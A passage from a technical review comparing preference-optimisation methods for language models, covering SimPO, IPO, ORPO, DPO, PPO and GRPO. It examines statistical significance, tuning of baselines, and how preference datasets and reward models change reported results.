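$$d = \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 5 \text{ nats per token}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d = \frac{0.5}{2.5} = 0.2 \text{ nats per token}.$$

At 0.2 nats, a typical token of the chosen response is about 22% more probable than a typical token of the rejected one. At 5 nats it is 148 times as probable. The weight on a pair's gradient is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$, and we can see how little it responds at the lower β:

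| Gap $d$ (nats per token) | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.50 | about 0 |

SimPO also has no reference model to limit the effect of this nearly constant push.

A tuned SimPO does much better on this kind of task. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, SimPO's best β was 20, the highest value they tried and 200 times Li's. With tuning, SimPO finished 1.3 points behind DPO at both model sizes. The data and tests differ from Li's, so the two deficits aren't directly comparable, but most of Li's 11.5-point deficit probably came from the settings. The only significant result in the 20-variant experiment is therefore poor evidence about SimPO.

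### SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters

With the same settings, SimPO scored highest of the five methods Li tried on the 7-billion-parameter model, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT. Li calls this a complete reversal of the small-model ranking and attributes it to scale.

The apparent reversal depends on how answers are extracted. Those scores count only answers in the required format, and they put SimPO first. Under a more flexible extraction rule, SimPO fell to 81.0% and DPO rose to 85.0%, which put SimPO fourth out of five, also behind IPO (83.1%) and KTO (82.5%). Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal. I think the choice of rule determines whether there is a reversal at all, since both rules are reasonable.

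The lead is also small for a test of 1,319 problems. At these accuracies each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so a two-point gap between equally good models isn't unusual. Li ran two seeds, but both gave the same score because of the seed bug described earlier. After fixing the bug, Li repeated the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter runs but not these.

Li also switched from training all the weights in the smaller models to using LoRA at 7 billion parameters. To rule out an effect from this change, Li ran LoRA at 3 billion parameters and found almost none. SimPO scored 6.90%, or 91 correct answers, with both kinds of training. This is a surprising coincidence for two different training methods, and it would be worth checking that the runs were really separate.

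### Why "no significant winner" doesn't mean "no difference"

If all 19 variants were exactly as good as DPO, and each test were independent with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and so accepts only p-values below 0.0026. This is a sensible guard against false winners, but it also means that a real improvement has to be very large to pass.

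ORPO beat DPO by 4.12 points, with a p-value of 0.013. An ordinary 95% interval for its lead, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. At the corrected threshold, the interval widens to roughly −2 to +10, so the data are compatible with both no gain and a gain larger than most papers on new methods report. DPOP, another variant, led DPO by 3.85 points with a p-value of 0.019 and also missed the corrected threshold.

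DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points over the five seeds. A variant with the same spread would have had to differ from DPO by about 6.2 points for the difference to be significant. With five runs per method, the power to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which Li equates with 1 point, is about 20% even before the correction, not the 80% Li states. ORPO's effect was 2.48 standard deviations and still wasn't significant.

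Li also reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same training loss under all five seeds, as the seed bug would cause, yet every method in the results table has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. If training was identical and the model always chose its most probable next token, as Li describes, each of those 12 methods should have had the same accuracy under every seed. The paper doesn't resolve this, so it's unclear what the standard deviations measure, and every p-value depends on them.

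IPO beat DPO in two experiments. After fixing the bug, Li trained both methods again with three seeds each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and the worst IPO run beat the best DPO run by 2.4 points. In the 20-variant experiment, IPO led by 2.6 points. Li puts both in a group of methods among which the choice hardly matters, but the repeated lead suggests a real difference at these settings. Tuning could still remove that lead, because both methods ran at β = 0.1. At that value, IPO stops widening the gap at 5 nats, while DPO can keep widening it.

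ORPO was the best variant in the experiment, but its lead may come from imitation rather than a better way of using preferences. Its loss includes an SFT term, and plain SFT beat DPO by about five points on this task.

Li concludes that the choice of loss changes scores by about 1 point, far less than model size does. The comparison with model size is convincing, but the 1-point estimate isn't, because averages range from 11.5 points below DPO to 4.1 above it. The differences nearly vanished on tests other than GSM8K. Five methods trained on GSM8K problems scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and SimPO came second. This supports Li's advice to expect little from a new loss on tasks other than the one used for training.

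Detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power at the corrected threshold would take about 40 runs per method, or 800 for all 20. Li's 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours, so 800 would take about 240, roughly what the whole project used. Those runs would measure performance at the default settings precisely, but using them to test eight settings of every method with five seeds each would do more to show whether any variant scores higher than DPO when both are tuned.

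## What a PPO baseline needs to perform well

A poor learning rate or β can ruin a DPO run, and PPO has both of those settings and many more. PPO also trains on text the policy generates during the run, whereas DPO's preference pairs are fixed. If the value model misjudges unfinished responses, the policy learns from the wrong advantages, and the faults it picks up carry into the next batch of training text. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), SFT typically has five to seven core settings, while PPO often has twelve or more, which interact. Testing every combination of three values for twelve settings would take 531,441 runs, so anyone who runs PPO leaves most settings at values someone else chose.

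### Three ingredients of a strong run

In 2024, DPO was winning academic comparisons, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined whether the way researchers ran PPO explained this discrepancy. They started with a basic version that used batches of 64 responses, then added three techniques one after another.

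They tested each version on chat and on code. For chat, they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 comparisons of assistant answers, and scored the results with a reward model that wasn't used in training. For code, they trained Code Llama 34B on two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContests, with a reward based on whether the program passed the tests. The APPS columns give the percentage of problems solved by at least one of five programs, and the CodeContests column gives the percentage solved by at least one of 1,000.

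| Training | HH-RLHF reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

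On chat, plain PPO already achieved nearly all of the gain, but on APPS it solved fewer than half as many problems as the SFT model it started from. A researcher who tested a PPO implementation only on chat could easily miss its flaws.

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch average from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\hat A_t = \frac{A_t - \mathrm{mean}(A)}{\mathrm{std}(A)}.$$

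Suppose half of a batch's programs pass and earn a reward of 10, while the rest earn 0. If an untrained value model predicts 0 everywhere, the raw advantages are 10 and 0, so the update makes passing programs more likely but doesn't push down the probability of failing ones. If the value model predicts 10 everywhere, the advantages are 0 and −10, and the policy learns only what to avoid. Normalising the advantages gives 1 and −1 in both cases. It also keeps updates at a similar size from batch to batch, which Adam does only in part because it divides by a running average.

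Large batches matter most when success is rare. If the model solves a typical problem 1% of the time, a batch of 64 programs has about a 53% chance of containing no correct one. For a batch of 512, the size Xu and colleagues chose, the chance is 0.6%. A batch without a success does harm when advantages are normalised. Because all the rewards are equal, the advantages consist mostly of the value model's errors, and dividing by their small standard deviation scales them up to the size of ordinary advantages. With batches of 64, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 33.7% on the introductory problems, the same as after SFT.

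The third ingredient lets the reference model follow the policy slowly, as a moving average of its weights:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta.$$

A moving reference limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far. If we trained to the optimum, made the result the new reference, and did this $k$ times, the known solution of the RLHF objective implies that each round would multiply the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. The final policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, which is the solution for a penalty of $\beta/k$ with the original reference. A moving reference helps when the SFT model solves few problems and a fixed reference would hold the policy near it. It is riskier with a learned reward model, because the penalty is also meant to stop the policy from exploiting that model's mistakes. Removing the penalty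 altogether isn't a substitute, since the 13B model averaged 15.1% on APPS with β at 0.1 and 13.0% with β at 0.

Xu and colleagues call large batches the most significant of the three ingredients. On introductory problems, though, normalisation added 20 points and large batches added 4. They added the ingredients one at a time in a single order, so the table doesn't show which matters most. Large batches might have added more if they had come first.

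### Tuned PPO against DPO

With all three ingredients, PPO beat ordinary DPO on every benchmark where Xu and colleagues ran both. They also tried iterated DPO. In each round, the model writes new responses, a reward model or the test cases label them, and the latest model becomes the reference for the next round. SafeRLHF is a set of about 30,000 comparisons labelled for both helpfulness and safety.

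| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory, 34B | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, 10@1k | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In the last row, the model writes 1,000 programs for each problem, runs them on the public tests, and submits ten to the hidden tests. Its score of 22.4% was a record at the time, above the 16.4% reached by AlphaCode, DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter system. AlphaCode still scored higher on the validation problems, by 21.0% to 19.7%. PPO's advantage over SFT depended on model size. At 7 billion parameters, PPO scored slightly below SFT on all three levels of APPS.

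PPO's lead over DPO in chat is weaker than the reward scores suggest. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Human raters also favored PPO, 45 to 29.

The SafeRLHF rows compare models trained on different data. PPO's reward model learned from all the pairs, while the DPO figures come from a run on a filtered set without the pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe. An appendix gives PPO's results with the same filters:

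| Training pairs | PPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe | DPO, helpfulness | DPO, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 | 99.5% | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Without pairs where both are unsafe | 5.88 | 92.6% | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Also without pairs where both are safe | −8.04 | 94.9% | −2.86 | 95.8% |

On the most heavily filtered data, DPO won on both measures. PPO's reward model had learned only about safety, and the policy often declined to answer. PPO still looks better if each method gets its best data, since no DPO run matches it on both safety and helpfulness. But PPO beat DPO on only two of the three datasets.

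DPO also got much less tuning. Xu and colleagues kept its learning rate at $10^{-6}$ in every experiment. For the main results, they also fixed β at 0.1 and searched only over batch size. In a side experiment on HH-RLHF, they tried β at 0.05 and 0.2, which made little difference (0.597 to 0.611). They never went below 0.05, although DPO's best β was between 0.003 and 0.01 in the searches described in earlier sections. For PPO, they tried four values of β and several batch sizes, added the two other ingredients, and trained for up to 16 passes over the prompts, choosing the best checkpoint on validation data.

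DPO's zero on CodeContests is the least trustworthy number in the comparison. After one pass over the data, the model's score fell from 15.2% to zero and most of the code it wrote was meaningless, which suggests that the updates were far too large or that the preference pairs didn't suit the model. A lower learning rate is the obvious thing to try, but it might only have brought DPO back to the SFT score. Even with near-perfect labels, iterated DPO scored below SFT on APPS at all three model sizes. The study provides good evidence that careless runs had made PPO look worse than it was. It provides much less evidence about how far PPO leads a tuned DPO, and Ivison and colleagues later put PPO's average advantage at 0.7 points.

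### The theorem about DPO's solutions

Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO has a weakness that tuning cannot remove. Their theorem states that every policy PPO can reach minimises the DPO loss, but so do some policies that PPO cannot reach.

The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. If a reward model fits the preference data as well as possible, substituting its optimal policy into the DPO loss gives the reward model's own loss, which is already at its minimum.

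For the second half, they use one prompt with three responses and a single preference pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. It reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero, and it doesn't include the third response's probability. DPO can therefore put 90% of the probability on that response, which nobody has judged. PPO can't, because its solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a finite number, and the third response's reference probability is zero.

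This works only because the reference probability is exactly zero. A language model's softmax gives every response some probability, however small. Suppose the reference gives $y_3$ one chance in a million. The policy in the middle row is then optimal for a reward model that scores $y_3$ above $y_1$ by

$$\beta \log \frac{0.9 / 10^{-6}}{0.1 / 0.5} = 0.1 \times \ln(4.5 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.5$$

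at β = 0.1. The reward model never saw $y_3$ either, so its training loss doesn't rule out such a score. Fully optimised PPO would then produce the same bad policy as DPO. Once every response has a positive probability, the two sets of solutions coincide, and the subset is no longer a proper one. (Driving $y_2$ all the way to zero takes an infinite reward gap, but this applies to both methods.)

PPO and DPO still differ in how they treat rare responses. A PPO policy is unlikely ever to sample a one-in-a-million response such as $y_3$, so it is unlikely to reinforce it. If $y_3$ does become common, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies. DPO can raise the probability of $y_3$ as a side effect of changing shared weights, and it draws no samples that could correct the change. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability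 of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such responses low.

DPO depends much more than PPO on starting from a model whose outputs resemble the preference data. On APPS, DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the pretrained Code Llama 13B and 12.8% when it started from the SFT version. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two starting points.

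### A condition on the reference model

A later theorem seems to qualify the link between the two methods. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write δ for a model's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With Δr as the difference in reward, the ideal RLHF policy satisfies

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

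If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, δ* is negative, and even the ideal policy assigns the rejected response a higher probability. By the theorem, DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens, meaning that $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} > -\Delta r/\beta$ for every pair.

The formula is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two optima can agree even when the condition fails. In the earlier example, annotators prefer response A three times out of four and β is 0.1, so Δr/β is 11 nats. If the reference model favours B by 20 nats, the condition fails, and the ideal RLHF policy has δ* = −20 + 11 = −9. The DPO loss over all the annotators' verdicts is lowest when $\sigma(\beta(\delta + 20)) = 0.75$, which also gives δ = −9.

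The error in the proof is the step that takes the RLHF optimum, raises δ slightly on a pair that violates the condition, and uses the resulting fall in the DPO loss as evidence. When a pair has only one preference label, the loss falls whenever δ rises, whether or not the condition holds, so the same step would show that DPO and RLHF are never equivalent. The loss falls because there is only one label per pair, which drives DPO's gap towards infinity and would do the same to the gap between a reward model's scores.

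Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs they checked violate the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. These are mostly pairs where the reference model prefers the rejected response, because the average Δr/β was only 0.20 nats, while δ for the reference model had a standard deviation of 46.69. Much of that spread probably reflects differences in length. The rewards were probably on some other scale, since an average of 0.20 implies a reward gap of 0.02, and under Bradley-Terry the preferred response in a typical pair would then win only 50.5% of the time.

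As Meng and colleagues pointed out, DPO can leave the rejected response more probable than the preferred one, and a poor reference model makes this more common. When Yang and colleagues deliberately degraded the reference model by training it on rejected responses, DPO scored between 15.5 and 17.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, while their own method, which adds a margin to the loss, scored between 24.3 and 27.6. PPO with a fixed reference has the same optimum as DPO, so it is just as vulnerable to a poor reference model. A moving-average reference can avoid this problem because it changes as the policy improves.

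### Seventeen algorithms with equal budgets

The largest comparison since then put PPO near the middle. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran 17 algorithms more than 3,500 times on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful, harmless answers. These are some of the win rates over the SFT model on 200 prompts, with a 7-billion-parameter judge:

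| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 56% | 59% |

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, without PPO's clip. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage from the group's rewards, as $(G_i - \mathrm{mean}(G))/\mathrm{std}(G)$. The DPO here uses new preferences collected during training, unlike the offline DPO in earlier sections.

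For every algorithm, the search tried three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations. This equal effort suits DPO better than PPO. PPO's three settings were the learning rate, the KL weight and the sampling temperature. The search left out the batch size, advantage normalisation and moving reference that had mattered so much on code, as well as every setting of the value model. On two of the three task and reward pairs, PPO's best learning rate was the lowest tried. Its best temperature on both summarisation runs was 2.0, the highest tried.

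A 10-point gap is a little more than two standard errors with 200 prompts, so PPO's deficit is probably real for these runs. Spangher and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which limits the size of each PPO update in addition to the KL penalty. The value model is at least as plausible a cause, because plain actor-critic, which has a value model but no clipping, scored within 2 points of PPO under both judges. They acknowledge that concentrating on one algorithm might yield better performance than their broad survey did.

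### PPO and GRPO since 2025

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says that methods without a value model have become the default for language models, partly because PPO's value model typically doubles the memory needed. Many comparisons now omit PPO. Li found that a GRPO variant scored 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 49.1% for DPO, at 1.5 billion parameters, but the core results don't include PPO.

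When researchers run both GRPO and PPO, the winner varies. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), a study of tool use in several languages, GRPO made the correct function call 66.9% of the time and PPO 58.4%, with the same reward and training budget. The paper attributes the gap to PPO normalising advantages over the whole batch, which mixes easy and hard prompts, instead of within each prompt. In *AgentArk* (2026), PPO led in six of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 points, which is effectively a tie. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes GRPO runs that collapse when a model calls tools over several turns, in settings where PPO tends to stay stable.

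GRPO can also be the under-tuned method. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) searched widely for PPO settings on a small Qwen3 model, then used the best configuration as the starting point for GRPO. This tunes PPO carefully, but settings that suit a method with a value model may not suit GRPO, which has none.

Several recent papers attribute PPO's problems to the value model. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that standard PPO failed on long chains of reasoning, and questioned the common practice of initializing the value model from the reward model, which has learned to score only finished answers. A second problem is the usual value of λ in generalized advantage estimation, where the final reward reaches a token $n$ steps earlier with weight $\lambda^n$. At λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens, that weight is 0.6%, so the training signal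 for early tokens in a long answer comes almost entirely from the value model's estimates. Xu and colleagues had set λ to 1, which avoids this problem.

Answers cut off at the length limit cause a subtler failure. Some researchers drop them from training because their rewards are noisy. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that dropping them for both the policy and the value model makes training maximize the average reward among completed answers. By that measure, a policy that finishes one answer in ten with an average reward of 0.9 scores higher than one that finishes every answer with an average of 0.6. In the paper's coding runs, reward among completed answers rose while the share of unfinished answers approached 100%.

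Their remedy excludes unfinished answers only when training the policy, gives less weight to prompts with noisy rewards when training the value model, and updates the value model in four smaller batches. Its best validation scores beat ordinary PPO's by a relative 14.9% on coding, 2.3% on mathematics and 9.5% on search questions. Each figure comes from one run per method, so the gain on mathematics could well be luck. Ordinary PPO's late collapses are harder to dismiss, and a new method compared against one of those runs would have beaten PPO easily.

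### Signs of a failed run

A reader can check for some of these signs in a published results table. The others require the training logs.

- The PPO model scores below the SFT model it started from, as plain PPO did on APPS. A small deficit can also mean that the task leaves little to gain, as at 7 billion parameters.
- The reward rises but the answers get worse. Spangher and colleagues print outputs from bad runs that consist of a single letter or of one word fragment repeated to the end. Reading twenty samples would catch this.
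- Answers suddenly become much shorter early in training. In the long-reasoning runs, this came before the drop in accuracy.
- More and more answers hit the length limit, even if the reward among completed answers is improving.
- The reward climbs and then collapses. A paper that reports only the final checkpoint may be reporting the collapse.
- The value model's explained variance, $1 - \mathrm{Var}(G - V)/\mathrm{Var}(G)$, is below zero. Subtracting its predictions then adds noise to the advantages, and a constant would do better. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of this number reliably predicts whether the value model helps or hurts.

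A run can pass all these checks and still be a weak baseline. With advantage normalisation but small batches, PPO roughly matched SFT on the introductory APPS problems and beat it on the harder ones, so its scores would have looked normal. It solved 4.6% of the competition problems, about half the 9.1% solved with the full recipe.

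## How preference data and reward models change the result

A DPO or PPO run with good settings can still be a weak baseline if its preference pairs or reward model are poor. In the experiments below, changing the dataset often changes a model's average score by several points, while switching between DPO and PPO on the same pairs changes it by about one. If a new method is trained on better data than its baseline, its lead can be larger than what the method itself contributes.

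### Fourteen datasets with DPO held fixed

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues measured the effects of data, algorithm and reward model in a single set-up. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, and scored every trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The average score weights each category equally. The models are old, but the relative sizes of the effects are still informative.

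They first ran DPO on 14 datasets with the same settings. The second column shows where the preferences came from.

| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | | 56.6 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 56.2 |
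| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| PRM800K | People | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | Models | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 56.9 |
| Capybara | Models | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 57.2 |
| Orca | Models | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 57.2 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
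| Nectar | Models | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Models | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | Models | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 61.0 |

The best and worst datasets are 9.5 points apart, and safety accounts for 5.6 of those points. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the gap shrinks to 4.8 points. Larger datasets were not reliably better, since HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the pairs.

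The last two rows use the same collection of prompts and responses. GPT-4 gave each response an overall score and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the preferred response by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall score raised DPO's average by 0.7 points.

Some of the spread probably comes from the training settings. Every run made three passes over its data at the same learning rate, so runs on the largest datasets had about 70 times as many updates as runs on the smallest. DPO's best settings can change with the dataset, so tuning each run separately might narrow the spread.

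### Newer evidence from UltraMix

The choice of data also strongly affects results for newer models. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, held the training settings fixed, ran DPO on five open datasets with eight models, and averaged each model's scores across 14 benchmarks. A Llama 3.1 8B model scored 50.1 after SFT and between 50.2 and 54.0 after DPO, depending on the dataset. A Qwen2.5 7B model rose from 56.6 to between 57.0 and 59.6.

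Which dataset gives better results depends on the test. The Llama model scored 9 points higher on the programming test HumanEval when trained on a dataset of coding preferences than when trained on UltraFeedback, but 12 points lower on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. A paper can therefore make either dataset look better by reporting only one kind of test.

Djuhera and colleagues also scored both responses in every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, the rejected response got the higher score in 20 to 30% of pairs. Those labels aren't necessarily wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too. Still, filtering on its scores helped. The researchers built a mixture called UltraMix from all five datasets, mostly keeping pairs with clear prompts and labels that matched the reward model's ranking. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO,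 the best of the original five on average. It beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

This lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers in effect tuned the data on the test. An earlier version with 170,000 pairs trailed TuluDPO on coding and instruction following, so they added 20,000 pairs aimed mainly at mathematics, coding and instruction following and tested again on the same benchmarks. The Llama model's average rose from 54.2 to 56.0. The gains on the other models make a lucky run an unlikely explanation, but new benchmarks would be a better check. Even so, a researcher who trained a new method on UltraMix and compared it with a DPO model trained on TuluDPO could report a two-point gain without having improved the algorithm.

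### DPO and PPO on the same pairs

To compare algorithms, Ivison and colleagues took five of their datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, which used a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same pairs.

They tuned both methods in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. For DPO, they tried three learning rates and three values of β, each ten times the last. This search was coarse, but the middle value worked best in both cases. For PPO, they tried four values of β, along with different batch sizes and numbers of passes. The last three columns show PPO's score minus DPO's in each category.

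| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

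PPO's average was higher than DPO's on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall. A paired t-test on the five differences gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the lead is probably real, though small. PPO's gain in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it averaged 0.9 points below DPO in the other five categories. PPO also gained 1.3 points on reasoning, perhaps because its models more often wrote out their steps before answering.

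With either algorithm, training on the best of these five datasets instead of the worst raises the score by 6.3 points. DPO trained on UltraFeedback beats PPO trained on Nectar by 2.3 points, but PPO wins by 3.8 if the datasets are swapped. Dataset size can also matter as much as the algorithm. DPO scored 57.8 with 500,000 StackExchange pairs and 56.7 with 60,908, a difference of 1.1 points, which is larger than PPO's lead over DPO on the smaller set.

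### Why a reward model's benchmark score isn't enough

PPO's result also depends on its reward model. Ivison and colleagues trained four, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, on either UltraFeedback or a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. They tested each one on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They also had the SFT model write 16 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-16. They then ran PPO with each reward model on UltraFeedback prompts. The last three columns give the results for the PPO policies.

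| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The 13B reward model trained on the mixture had the best RewardBench score but produced the worst policy. Best-of-16 sampling ranked the best reward model for PPO first but the second-best last. The larger UltraFeedback reward model raised the GSM8K score by 5 points and barely changed the other scores. The GSM8K gain accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.6-point rise in the average.

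Changing the reward model also changed the best β for PPO. With the 13B UltraFeedback model, overall performance dropped sharply as β fell, but with the 70B version it was better at 0.0325 than at 0.05. A researcher who switches reward models and keeps the old β may test PPO at a poor setting. They wouldn't see the problem in AlpacaEval 2 scores, which were highest at the lowest β even though GSM8K accuracy had fallen.

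Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects with a more varied set of reward models. In *RewardBench 2*, they introduced a harder benchmark for reward models and ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from the same SFT model, Tülu 3 8B. On nine tests, the SFT model averaged 54.1, and a DPO model trained on the Tülu preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models used for PPO | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy average |
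|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tülu 3 model, with Tülu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately made poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, with only other preference data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |

PPO finished 5.8 points behind DPO with the highest-scoring of the 17 reward models, but 0.4 points ahead with one that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark. The policy and the Llama Instruct reward models came from the same pre-trained model, so sharing a base model wasn't enough for PPO to do well. Those reward models did best at picking from 16 answers. One plausible reason this didn't carry over to PPO is that best-of-16 only chooses among answers the SFT model already writes, whereas PPO moves the policy towards new answers, where the reward model's errors may be larger.

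The 0.4-point lead is weak evidence for PPO, because Malik and colleagues compare PPO's best checkpoint across several settings with one finished DPO model. The results where PPO scored below DPO are more convincing, since PPO had the same advantage there.

Even reward models with nearly equal accuracy can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Two of them had accuracies within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. Qwen3-8B improved when trained with one and collapsed when trained with the other, although the reward kept rising in both runs. On one benchmark, the reward model behind the collapse gave the wrong reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other. The paper also reports correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between a reward model's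 accuracy and the trained policy's average score. These correlations are rough because they come from only a few reward models, several trained by the researchers themselves.

Suppose a paper reports a two-point win over a PPO baseline that used one small reward model. If that reward model matched the policy and its prompts, a larger one might add less than a point to PPO's broad average, and the win would probably survive. The larger model might add five points on mathematics alone. If the researchers chose the reward model for its benchmark score and it didn't match the policy, PPO could score three to six points below its potential, as in the runs by Malik and colleagues. Rerunning PPO with a second reward model, and tuning β for it, would show how much the result depends on the choice of reward model. None of these experiments used a reward model with fewer than 8 billion parameters,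 so they don't show how far a much smaller one would lower PPO's score.

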